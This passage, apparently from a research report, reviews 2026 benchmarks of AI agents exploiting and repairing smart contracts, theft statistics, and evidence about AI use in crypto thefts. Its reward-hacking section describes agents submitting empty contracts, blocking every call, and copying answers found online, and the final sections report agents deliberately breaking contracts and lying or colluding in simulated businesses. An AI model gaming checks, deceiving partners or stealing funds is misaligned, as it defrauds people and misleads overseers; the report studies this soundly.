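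An agent's Detect score is therefore a poor guide to what it could steal. It couldn't exploit some of the flaws it finds, and it might do better at finding flaws if it had a balance to check.

### Scores for newer models

The newest published EVMbench scores appear to come from Gao and colleagues, who tested only Detect, using the tool versions available in late May 2026. Without added skills, GPT-5.5 scored 65.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 51.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 39.2% and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 30.0%. The best score three months earlier was 45.6%. Some of the gain could come from contamination, because the audits had been public for longer and the benchmark had been out since February. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which matters less for their own comparison of the same model with and without skills.

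A smaller test from November 2026 gives some idea of what newer models can do. Dedaub, a security firm, had AI agents review the code from eight of its past audits without seeing the reports. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes one round in June and another in the autumn that included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Six of the audits covered code in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum, and that code contained 22 serious flaws.

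| Solidity flaws found | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a single short prompt | 23% | 45% |
| Best purpose-built agent | 40% | 60% |
| All agents together | 59% | 73% |

A plain model in the autumn therefore did better than the best purpose-built agent in June. Purpose-built agents still had an advantage, but they cost far more to run. The most expensive used about $756 of computing per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. That price may be worth paying for a developer protecting one valuable contract but too high for a thief searching thousands.

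Across all eight audits, the agents together found 17 of the 22 critical and high-severity flaws but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. The missed flaws tended to involve a project's own business logic and accounting. The sample is small, with one run per agent. Dedaub also sells human audits, so it has an interest in Mansouri's conclusion that AI alone isn't enough.

EVMbench gives agents credit only for listed flaws, so they would earn nothing for finding real flaws that the original audits missed. In this test, Dedaub's auditors reviewed the agents' most severe findings by hand and confirmed 16 serious flaws of this kind, two of them high severity.

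## CyberChainBench: 541 past thefts, and why repair scores lowest

Huang and colleagues at Ohio State University and the University of Washington released CyberChainBench in June 2026. It covers 541 past thefts on nine blockchains that run Ethereum-style contracts, with separate tasks for detection, exploitation and repair. The best agent repaired only 23.4% of the flaws. On EVMbench, GPT-5.2 repaired about 90% once it knew which mechanism was broken, and CyberChainBench gives agents more help than that. Agents did much better at stealing than at repairing, but part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose and scored the cases.

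### What the agent knows in each task

| Task | What the agent knows in advance | What earns credit | Cases | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The contract has a flaw | Naming both the kind of flaw and the function that contains it | 541 | 37.5% |
| Exploitation | The kind of flaw and the function | The share of the historical thief's takings that the agent also takes | 200 | 43.7% |
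| Repair | The kind of flaw, the function and the transactions of the original attack | Stopping the attack while past legitimate transactions still work | 94 | 23.4% |

The agent has 30 minutes per case, and only its best attempt counts. The software tests exploits and repairs by running them on a forked blockchain, and scores detection by comparing the agent's labels with the correct ones. Huang and colleagues turned off the models' safety filters for the main tests where they could.

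An agent gets credit for detection only if it names both the right kind of flaw and the right function. GPT-5.5 named the right kind in 56.4% of cases. An agent that always answered "accounting error" would get the kind right 32% of the time.

The exploitation task tells the agent which function is flawed, so it doesn't test whether an agent can both find a flaw and exploit it. The researchers designed it this way so that an agent that missed a flaw wouldn't lose points twice. If detecting and exploiting were unrelated skills, an agent that had to do both would take about 16% of the historical amount on average (37.5% × 43.7%). The true figure is probably higher, because flaws that are easy to detect are often easy to exploit, and an agent can exploit a flaw it has labelled wrongly.

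### Counting shares of a theft

Instead of adding up dollars as SCONE-bench does, CyberChainBench compares each exploit with the original theft:

score = agent's takings ÷ historical thief's takings (at most 1)

The 43.7% is the average of these scores over 200 cases, so every theft has the same weight. Because scores are capped, an agent that takes twice as much as the original thief scores the same as one that matches the thief, so the scores can't show whether AI would make thefts larger.

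The best exploitation result came from GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. It extracted $57.4 million for $2.39 per case, or about $478 for all 200. A real thief couldn't expect anything like that return, because the agent was told which contracts to attack and where to look in each one.

The dollar total is still a poor guide to skill. Claude Opus 4.7 took $45.5 million, almost $12 million less than GPT-5.5, but their scores were close, at 42.3% and 43.7%. The 1.4-point gap equals about three complete thefts out of 200.

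### How a simulated theft unfolds

Huang and colleagues also tracked how the amount taken grew during each run. Typically, the agent reads code and reasons about the flaw for a long time without gaining anything. Then it works out how to exploit the flaw, often confirms this with a small transaction, and takes the full sum within the next few steps. The strongest models worked out the exploit sooner and more reliably than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which more often stalled with only part of the money.

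In the last stage, the agents were following instructions to scale up after a first success and continue until the profit stopped growing. Failed attempts also carried no penalty. The pattern is therefore evidence that agents can quickly turn a small theft into a large one, but not that they would choose to do so without such instructions.

The agents that failed on all 22 recent thefts collected by Peng and colleagues also spent most of their time reading code, so they may have stalled in the same long first stage with no gain. If so, they may have made a lot of progress despite scoring zero, and a modest improvement in a model could turn many of these failures into complete thefts at about the same time.

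The small trial wouldn't give a victim much warning either. A thief can run it on a private fork, so the first transaction on the live blockchain could be the one that takes everything. A company might notice the earlier stages, but only if it runs the model the thief is using.

### Why a repair is harder to get right

An exploit needs only one sequence of transactions that works, while a repair has to block that sequence without changing anything else the contract does. At SafeMoon, anyone could destroy the liquidity pool's tokens. Deleting the function that destroys tokens would have prevented the theft, but it would also have blocked legitimate uses of the function. A good repair has to block the theft and still allow those uses, which requires understanding what the developers wanted the function to do.

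CyberChainBench tests repairs by replaying real transactions. It replaces the original contract with the repaired one on a fork of the blockchain and runs the historical attack, which must fail or take less than 1% of what it originally took. It then replays past transactions in which ordinary users called the same part of the contract, and all of them must still work as before.

Passing all of these checks is hard even for a nearly correct repair. For example, if a repair has an independent 95% chance of preserving each of 20 legitimate transactions, it has only a 36% chance of preserving all of them (0.95²⁰).

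Gemini 3.1 Pro would have come first in repair if the benchmark had checked only whether the attack failed. Its repairs stopped the theft in 93 of 94 cases (98.9%), more than any other model's, but only one (1.1%) also passed the second check by keeping legitimate transactions working. Gemini's runs cost $21.86 per case, so the one acceptable repair cost about $2,050.

Repairing a deployed contract is also difficult because the replacement program has to work with the balances and settings that the old one left behind. A change that looks harmless in the source code can make the new program read that data incorrectly. EVMbench's repair task avoids some of these problems. OpenAI also made sure that an agent could fix every flaw in that task without stopping the project's code from compiling with the tests. These differences may explain much of the gap between 90% on EVMbench and 23.4% on CyberChainBench.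 The age of the models can't explain it, because CyberChainBench tested newer ones.

### Does attack outrun defence?

The gap between 43.7% for exploits and 23.4% for repairs does not show that AI helps thieves more than defenders, because the two scores measure different things. An exploit that takes half the money gets half the credit, while a repair that breaks one of 20 legitimate transactions gets none. To compare them fairly, we would need to know how often agents took the full amount, or how many legitimate transactions each repair preserved.

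The tasks also use different cases. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of the 541 thefts, because each case needed an upgradeable contract, published source code and a record of legitimate transactions through the same function. The best score corresponds to 22 repairs out of 94, which is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 33%. Huang and colleagues add that performance on hard cases drops most steeply for repair. Opus 4.7 scored 11.1% on hard repair cases, which could be as few as one success in nine.

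The scoring could be too strict for some repairs and too lenient for others. If an accounting error makes a contract pay everyone slightly too much, a correct repair should change what ordinary users receive, and a test that requires unchanged behaviour might reject it. The software also replays only the attack that happened, which the agent has seen, so a repair could pass by blocking that attack while leaving the contract open to a variation.

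Some agents have scored higher on repair than on exploitation in tests on ordinary software, so the low repair scores in CyberChainBench don't reflect a general rule. Zhang and colleagues report in *BountyBench* that OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 90% on repair and 32.5% on exploitation, and Claude Code scored 87.5% and 57.5%. The custom agents were more balanced, at 45% to 60% on repair and 40% to 67.5% on exploitation.

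High repair scores may owe a lot to easy grading, however. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested 11 agents on 213 repairs to ordinary software and applied progressively stricter checks. These are the results for the top three agents:

| What the repair had to do | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Stop the original attack | More than 97% |
| Stop related attacks too | 75% to 82% |
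| Stop related attacks and preserve normal behaviour | About half |

On an earlier benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that agents often added a check where the program crashed. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of the cases where the developers had fixed the bug elsewhere. Such a check stops the crash but may leave the cause in place.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a similar problem in PHP, a programming language used for websites. A PHP function crashed when it received an unexpected mixture of input types. One repair rejected all such mixtures, which stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests but also broke some calls that PHP is supposed to allow. Only a test that PHP's developers had added with their own repair caught this error. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports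 that the newest model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time.

Le and colleagues call a repair that stops the attack but breaks part of the program "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it creates false confidence. This seems too strong for smart contracts. If a thief is about to empty a contract, blocking everyone from using it for a few hours may be the best available option, and Gemini's crude repairs could do that. If the same change were left in place permanently, it might lock up the money it was meant to protect.

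CyberChainBench is good evidence that, in mid-2026, agents could not safely repair live contracts without human help, even when they knew where the flaw was and could study the attack. It is much weaker evidence about whether thieves or defenders have the advantage overall. The repair score leaves out flaws that developers fix before launch, when there are no users to disrupt. It also leaves out contracts that nobody can upgrade, where even a perfect repair could not be applied.

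Mistakes can also have worse consequences for a developer than for a thief. A thief can fail on a fork as often as the budget allows and lose only the money spent running the model. A developer can test repairs on a fork too, but past transactions don't cover everything users might do next, and an error in a live contract can harm those users.

### Agents that earned points without doing the task

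Reward hacking means earning points on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues saw it twice while building CyberChainBench and changed the scoring each time.

An early version of the exploitation task gave a 0.3-point bonus to any submission that compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a runnable program. Agents collected the bonus by submitting empty contracts. The current version gives credit only for money taken.

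In the repair task, agents stopped the theft by making the flawed function reject every call, which also blocked all legitimate users. In response, Huang and colleagues added the replay of past legitimate transactions, so this kind of repair now scores zero.

Nearly all of Gemini's repairs still broke legitimate use under the new rule, so removing the reward apparently didn't stop the behaviour. The instructions may have contributed. Under them, a repair that blocked the attack but broke normal operations would earn partial credit, although the published scoring rule gives it none. Gemini may also have tried to write proper repairs and failed, so we can't tell how many of the 93 were deliberate shortcuts.

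Detection had the reverse problem. Some agents named the right kind of flaw but scored zero because their wording differed from the answer key. Huang and colleagues now accept equivalent terms.

Agents can also find the answers in the test environment. Le and colleagues caught one agent using web search to fetch the developers' own repair. Pogorelec says it did this within its first four tool calls. Another agent found an earlier related repair in the project's version history and copied it almost line for line. A third read a configuration file that pointed to the correct answer. A good human developer would also search the history, so it is hard to call that cheating, but the resulting score doesn't measure the ability to write a repair.

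CyberChainBench blocks general web access, so agents can't look up published accounts of the theft. It allows connections only to the models, to services that provide contracts' source code and to archives of blockchain data. Public blockchain records may still contain the original attack and any later repair, so the limits on what agents can retrieve are important. Before releasing EVMbench, OpenAI's team tried to cheat the grader for its exploitation task and blocked the methods they found.

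These episodes are evidence of how agents pursue a score they are given. An agent that submits an empty contract for a bonus is not trying to steal anything, and we can infer little from its behaviour about whether it would steal without being asked.

### Are the later thefts really unseen?

Scores were lower on the 86 thefts from 2025 onwards. Most of these thefts happened before the knowledge cutoffs of the two strongest models, although Huang and colleagues treat them as falling after every model's cutoff. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-5.5 gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025, and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data up to January 2026.

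Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on the older thefts to 20.9% on the newer ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. Fewer people may have written about the newer thefts by the time the training data was collected, or the flaws may have been harder to identify.

The drop in exploitation scores is less certain. Opus 4.7 fell from 44.9% to 38.8%, but if the 200 exploitation cases have the same mix of dates as the full set, only about 32 are from 2025 or later, so the six-point drop could easily be chance. A better test would use only thefts from after January 2026, but the benchmark can't contain many of those.

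### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy or withdraw it later, so a thief who uses one doesn't depend on any company's permission. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, did almost as well on exploitation as the best closed models and cost far less:

| Model | Exploitation score | Cost per case |
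|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | $14.92 |

DeepSeek achieved 84% of GPT-5.5's score at about 15% of the cost, and its $44.7 million in simulated revenue nearly equalled Opus 4.7's. Price was a bad predictor of results among these four models, since the most expensive one came last.

The task probably suits a cheaper model because it is short and the agent knows where the flaw is. DeepSeek matched GPT-5.5 on the easy thefts, which take a single step. On thefts of medium difficulty, which typically combine several steps with borrowed money, it scored 36.9% to GPT-5.5's 50.5%. Only 7.4% of DeepSeek's repairs passed both checks.

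The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in other kinds of hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on short tasks that test a single skill. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier. The price difference was larger than in CyberChainBench. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

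AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Much of the open-weight models' improvement was recent. In Peng and colleagues' tests a few months earlier, the open-weight model GLM-5 ranked 25th of 26 configurations at finding EVMbench's flaws. It did better on the real thefts, finding the flaw in nine of 21, but like every other model, it exploited none.

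In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Lee (2026) gave a later version of GLM, GLM 5.3, security repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published repair shows an attacker where the flaw is, much as CyberChainBench's exploitation task does.

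Upgradeable contracts have an advantage here because an upgrade takes effect for all of a contract's users at once. But developers often reuse one another's code, and the upgrade doesn't fix other contracts with the same flaw. Their owners would have to notice the repair and apply it before a thief with a cheap model noticed it and exploited the flaw.

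## Thefts from live contracts in 2026 and the evidence that AI was used

Thefts from live contracts increased in 2026, as would be expected if AI agents can steal from smart contracts as cheaply as the benchmarks suggest. But contract flaws accounted for only a small part of the money lost, and the evidence linking AI to particular thefts is mostly circumstantial.

### Losses in 2026

Most counts of cryptocurrency thefts come from companies that trace stolen funds or sell security services. TRM Labs, one of these companies, counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, in its report *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High as Losses Fall Below*. Smart contract exploits made up 125 of the 207. That is about 50% more than the number of hacks of all kinds a year earlier, so contract exploits rose by at least that much.

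Total losses fell over the same period, from $2.3 billion to $972 million. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, notes that a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit inflated the 2025 figure. The median loss in 2026 was about $219,000, but two April thefts from DeFi projects, $292 million from KelpDAO and $285 million from Drift, made up 59% of the 2026 total.

Neither of the April thefts exploited a flaw in a smart contract, according to Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year*. The Defiant reports that attackers at KelpDAO compromised a system that approves transfers between blockchains, and it approved a fraudulent transfer. TRM Labs attributes both thefts to groups linked to North Korea.

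Two other counts divide the money much as TRM Labs does. One is from the security firm Blockaid, reported by Unchained, and the other is from CertiK, reported by Rivas (2026) in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*.

| Count | Period | Total losses | Stolen keys, wallets or infrastructure | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | January to June | $972 million | 76% | 24% |
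| Blockaid | January to June | about $1.07 billion | 74% | 26% |
| CertiK | November | $268 million | 77% | 23% |

The last column gives an upper limit on losses from contract flaws because it includes other kinds of theft. In the TRM Labs count, for example, $24 million came from a physical attack on a victim. That leaves at most $209 million for the 125 contract exploits, or an average of about $1.7 million each.

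The *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* from Beosin, another security firm, attributes $713 million to 94 incidents involving vulnerable contracts, more than three times the maximum implied by the TRM Labs figures. Some of the gap may come from how the firms classify thefts. But counting KelpDAO as a contract theft would raise the TRM Labs maximum only to about $500 million, so the firms must also disagree about other cases or the amounts stolen. Beosin attributes another $630 million to social engineering (attacks that deceive people), so contract flaws make up at most 53% of its total.

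### The Binance theft and the share the benchmarks cover

A theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October was several times larger than all the losses in the first half of the year combined. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes it as the largest in the history of cryptocurrency and attributes it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Deutscher's *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the amount stolen.

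On Ethereum, the attacker submitted valid signed authorisations that let one of Binance's wallets run the attacker's code, then used that code to empty the wallet. Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026) disputes that someone stole a key. Either way, the attacker needed authorisations that the blockchain would accept as Binance's own, and the benchmarks don't test whether an agent could get them.

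The aftermath also shows that a balance on a fork overstates what a thief can keep. Issuers of some dollar-tracking tokens can freeze them, and they began doing so within an hour. Before that, the attacker had hurriedly swapped $325 million of these tokens for ether worth $285 million, losing 12% of their value.

A large theft in September is harder to classify. Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) describes how hackers created unbacked tokens on Liquid, a network connected to Bitcoin, and exchanged them for about 4,000 real bitcoin. The code flaw they exploited was in the software that validates the network's transactions, not in a smart contract. The hackers called themselves white-hats and returned 85% of the money after the developer repaired the flaw. As of 9 September, they still had $47 million.

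There is no complete total for 2026 yet. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) gives losses of $6.48 billion for October and $268.8 million for November. Adding PeckShield's $136 million for August, the Liquid theft and the TRM Labs total for the first half gives a rough total of a little over $8 billion, with July and the rest of September missing. Binance accounts for more than three-quarters of that total.

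Contract flaws account for at most about 7% of this sum using TRM Labs' classification for the first half, or 13% using Beosin's. For both limits, we assume that contract flaws caused every loss in August and every loss in October except Binance's. So even an agent that could exploit every vulnerable contract would have played no part in stealing most of the money taken in 2026.

The share of incidents better matches what the benchmarks measure, since attackers exploited contracts in about 60% of the hacks that TRM Labs counted. But these counts probably leave out the smallest cases, such as the $1,000 theft that Xiao and colleagues reported.

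### Truebit and contracts with hidden source code

The most specific claim about AI and contract theft concerns contracts whose developers never published the source code. Chainalysis reported in June 2026 that attackers had taken at least $36.7 million over six months from projects using such contracts. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, the report argues that attackers can use language models to go through thousands of contracts, reconstruct readable code from the bytecode, and rank the targets by how much money they might yield.

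The argument is plausible because hidden code used to offer some protection. A reconstruction usually lacks the names and comments that explain what each part of a program is for, so a person may need days to understand it. Few thieves would spend that long on a contract that might have no flaw. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* says that language models can look for arithmetic errors, missing access controls and unchecked inputs in this kind of code far faster than people can.

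Truebit, which provides computing services for blockchain projects, lost $26.2 million of the $36.7 million, or 71%. In January, a thief exploited a flaw in how one of its contracts calculated prices. The Record reports that security companies traced 8,535 ether, worth $26.44 million, leaving Truebit. Accounts differ on whether the remaining $10.5 million came from three or four other projects.

These cases are too few to establish a trend, and thefts from hidden contracts are not new. They make up about a fifth of the cases in CyberChainBench, most of which date from before 2025. The $36.7 million is only about 4% of what TRM Labs counted as stolen in the first half of 2026. To show that AI had made hidden contracts less safe, analysts would need to compare how often thieves stole from them before and after capable models became available, and do the same for contracts with published code.

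Hidden code can also be unsafe even without AI, because hiding it deters honest researchers as well as thieves, so a flaw may survive for years until someone looks. Truebit's contract was old, according to DL News, and tools for analysing bytecode existed before language models could analyse it.

DL News reports that nobody had confirmed the use of AI at Truebit, though one expert it quotes, Urrutia, considered the theft a likely candidate for it. The later SCONE-bench rerun is some evidence against a fully autonomous theft, because the only two models that exploited Truebit's contract in that test came out after January. The Anthropic models available at the time of the theft probably couldn't have done it alone, at least with the test's scaffold. They could still have helped a skilled person read the code, and the rerun didn't include other companies' models.

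The benchmarks provide little evidence about the ability that most worries Chainalysis, which is exploiting contracts whose source code isn't published. In A1, SCONE-bench and the search of 2,849 contracts, agents were given the published source code. CyberChainBench includes contracts without it, but its main exploitation score doesn't separate them from the rest. A direct test would give an agent the same contracts twice, once with the source code and once with only the bytecode. If the scores were similar, hiding the source code would offer little protection against AI.

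### What would prove that AI was involved

A blockchain transaction shows which address sent it, what it did and when, but not who controls the address or how they wrote the exploit. An AI can write the same exploit as a person, and many thefts probably involve both.

It can take a trial to establish who carried out a theft. The 2021 theft from Uranium, which dominated A1's dollar total, led to the prosecution of a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland. His lawyers argued that prosecutors could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. The jury convicted him after about two hours of deliberation, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports. To establish AI's role in a 2026 theft, investigators would also have to find out how the thief wrote the code.

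The best evidence would be an AI company's records of the thief's account. If those records contained the exploit before the theft, and the exploit matched the transactions on the blockchain, there would be little doubt that the thief had used AI. The records could also show how much the person contributed, which matters for the claims about autonomy. But a thief who runs an open-weight model leaves no such records, so thieves could be using AI even if no AI company reported it.

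Court documents are also strong evidence, because investigators can seize devices and demand records, and the defence can challenge what they find. But a mention of ChatGPT in a criminal case doesn't mean that AI found a flaw or wrote an exploit. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto* describes a former FBI supervisor who allegedly memorised seed phrases, the lists of words that give access to a wallet, and used them to steal the money. He also allegedly asked ChatGPT about leaving the country. The chats may help prosecutors, but they concern what he planned to do after the theft.

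Tools and instructions that a hacker leaves behind can be nearly as informative. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, reports on attacks in which the hacker's requests to the AI became known. This is good evidence that an unskilled person can use AI for real break-ins, though the victims were companies, not smart contracts. A thief can also own an AI tool without having used it for a particular theft, so investigators would still need to match the tool's output to the attack.

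The opinions of experts who have studied an attack are weaker evidence. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that, according to TRM Labs, the attackers behind the April thefts appear to have used AI to choose targets and design exploits. The thefts also seemed much more sophisticated than earlier ones. Sophistication alone doesn't distinguish AI from a well-funded team with months to prepare, and North Korean groups were stealing huge sums before these models existed, though analysts with access to unpublished evidence may have good reasons for their view. The April thefts also relied on compromised infrastructure, so evidence that AI was used in them would not confirm the benchmark findings about contracts.

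The timing and style of attacks are the weakest evidence that AI was used. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that attackers were making identical attempts on many contracts at once and probing thousands of them within minutes. He said this was "consistent with AI-driven automation", but also with scripted activity. An ordinary script seems the better explanation for identical attempts. The agents in the benchmarks study each contract and write an exploit for it, so their attempts would usually differ. They also practise on a fork, so their failures don't appear on the public blockchain. An AI might have written the script, but we can't tell from the pattern of transactions.

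OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links AI to thefts from KelpDAO, Drift and another project, Zerion, and describes AI as enabling large-scale attacks. But an AI system generated the summary from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. The entry is a useful guide to what journalists reported in April, but it isn't a separate investigation, and repeating their claims can make weak evidence look stronger.

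### Did new models cause the rise in thefts?

Mitchell Amador, the chief executive of Immunefi, has blamed AI models for a "vulnerability apocalypse" in cryptocurrency security, according to a headline carried by LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Immunefi runs bug bounty programmes and sells other security services, so it benefits when projects worry about attacks. Chainalysis also sells products for preventing attacks. These commercial interests are a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, though they don't make the companies' claims wrong.

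The timing of the rise in hacks loosely fits a role for AI. TRM Labs counted 84 hacks in the first quarter of 2026, one more than in the whole first half of 2025, and 123 in the second quarter. PeckShield's monthly count of major hacks reached 64 in November, four times the January figure. TRM Labs says the increase in the first half was steady and not concentrated in a single month. If one powerful model had caused the rise, we might expect a jump soon after its release. A steady rise better fits thieves gradually adopting a series of models, but it also fits many explanations that don't involve AI.

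TRM Labs' half-year report attributes the growing number of incidents to the growing number of DeFi projects, tokens and contracts, and doesn't mention AI. More targets would lead to more thefts even if thieves were no better at finding flaws. But this could explain the whole increase only if the number of targets worth robbing had grown about two and a half times in a year, or if the new contracts were also less secure.

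Thieves may also be returning to old contracts. Many still hold money although their developers have moved on, and some contain errors that newer programming tools would prevent. The Truebit theft fits this explanation. AI could be the reason thieves are returning, because cheap automated searches would make it worthwhile to go back through code that people had stopped checking.

A third possible explanation for the continued rise in the number of thefts is that contracts hold more money, which would make them more attractive targets. Higher prices can't explain the rise, because ether fell by about 45% in 2026. The figures for Truebit imply a price of about $3,100 in January, and CoinLab lists about $1,700 in early December. Deposits could have grown enough to make up for the lower prices.

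Better counting may also account for some of the increase, since security firms now monitor more blockchains automatically and small thefts are easy to miss. But it can't easily explain the fourfold rise in PeckShield's count within one year, unless the firm changed its methods or its definition of a major hack.

AI probably explains some of the rise, but how much is unknown. Models can write working exploits, searching for vulnerable contracts is cheap, and thieves have an obvious reason to use them. The benchmark results also give reason to expect more small contract thefts. A more convincing estimate would compare the rate of thefts among contracts of similar age and value from year to year. If that rate jumped while the number of targets and the money in them stayed the same, the evidence that AI contributed would be much stronger.

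### What defenders found with AI

Defenders used similar agents during the same period. EvoPoC, the Ethereum Foundation's agents and the agents in Dedaub's test all found real flaws, but their findings don't show how often thieves used AI.

Loss figures leave out thefts that might have happened if developers hadn't repaired the flaws first. AI could therefore make both attackers and developers much better at finding flaws while losses stay flat or fall. Amador says that "protocol security has improved dramatically", and Protos reports that average losses per incident are well below their 2022 peak. This may be compatible with Amador's warning about vulnerabilities if well-funded projects have used the new tools to protect themselves and smaller ones haven't.

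Protos argues that better security has also pushed thieves seeking large sums towards deceiving employees and taking over their computers. AI can help with these attacks too. LCX reports that Chainalysis found impersonation scams rose by more than 1,400% in 2025, with criminals using AI-generated faces and videos. If safer contracts lead thieves to target people instead, losses from contract flaws could fall while AI's contribution to theft grows.

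## How agents behave when their goal is to make money

In all the benchmarks described so far, a person told the agent to attack a contract, find its flaws or repair it. The scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether an agent with an ordinary goal, such as making money, would steal if theft were the easiest way to reach it.

An experiment on whether agents tend to break the law for money would need a lawful way to earn it, an unlawful shortcut that pays better, and instructions that don't tell the agent to take the shortcut. With smart contracts, a researcher could give an agent a wallet on a fork of a blockchain, ask it to increase the balance by trading, and leave a vulnerable contract where the agent will find it. Marino and Juels call for tests of agents' tendency to cause harm before developers give them access to cryptocurrency, and describe existing benchmarks as promising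 but incomplete. There may be no published experiment with wallets or contracts that meets all three conditions. The nearest evidence comes from simulated businesses, where the shortcut is a broken promise, a lie or a price-fixing deal.

### Breaking agreements that are easy to keep

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in catering contracts. The contracts were written in ordinary language, and no program enforced them. Over 11 weeks, the customer made payments in some weeks, and the supplier bought ingredients and delivered dishes in the others. The prompt simply told each agent to maximise its utility, which meant profit for the supplier and the value of the dishes plus any money left over for the customer.

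The researchers paired each model with a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the other party did. An agent that broke the contract first was therefore cheating a reliable partner. These are the results for suppliers over 180 contracts:

| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 |
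| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| Contract-keeping program | 2.8% | $49.00 |

The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. It ended with an average of $366, about 6% more than the $344 averaged by the contract-keeping program in the same role.

When prices and deliveries varied at random, agents regularly broke even contracts they had a 95% chance of being able to keep, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary AI-assisted analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'. The profits fit that difference, since Gemini broke contracts in 16% of games as a supplier and still earned less than the program, which looks more like bad planning than clever cheating.

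It is less clear that the agents violated their instructions. The game had no courts, no reputation to lose and no second contract, so withholding the last payment was the best move for an agent that cared only about utility. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Earnings also fell, and suppliers earned much less than the program. The agents seem to have mostly followed the rule against breaking contracts once it was stated. This is still a problem for an owner who tells an agent to make money and assumes it will follow unstated rules.

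A smart contract could prevent this kind of cheating by holding the customer's money until the goods arrive, provided it received reliable confirmation of delivery.

### Lies and cartels in simulated vending businesses

In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

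*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 Arena runs with 13 models. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and the researchers found nothing in the prompts that encouraged or forbade deception or collusion. They used an AI judge and the simulation's records to check the emails for false factual claims, manipulation, collusion and threats. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, including some from every run. Judges from two other model families gave similar rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.

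About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about payments or deliveries, and about 21% involved collusion. Many of the false claims may not have been lies. Li and colleagues had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, 131 of which contained false claims. They found explicit intent in none of those 131 and in 33 (38%) of the other 87. The true figures could be higher, because a summary can leave out relevant reasoning. The researchers also found knowing misrepresentation in the reasoning behind 69 emails that had looked innocent.

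Ignorance is also a poor explanation for the agents' false claims about payments. They could have checked all 137 claims against their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The agents were also unreliable in ordinary emails, where they kept only 31.5% of their promises to send money or goods, compared with 56.9% in misaligned emails, such as those proposing price-fixing.

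An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if it had recently received one from the same partner (1.65 times the odds) or if its stock was low (1.58 times). The effect of low stock was weaker with the other two judges, and falling revenue had no detectable effect. More capable models did not misbehave more, and misconduct became less common as the simulated year went on.

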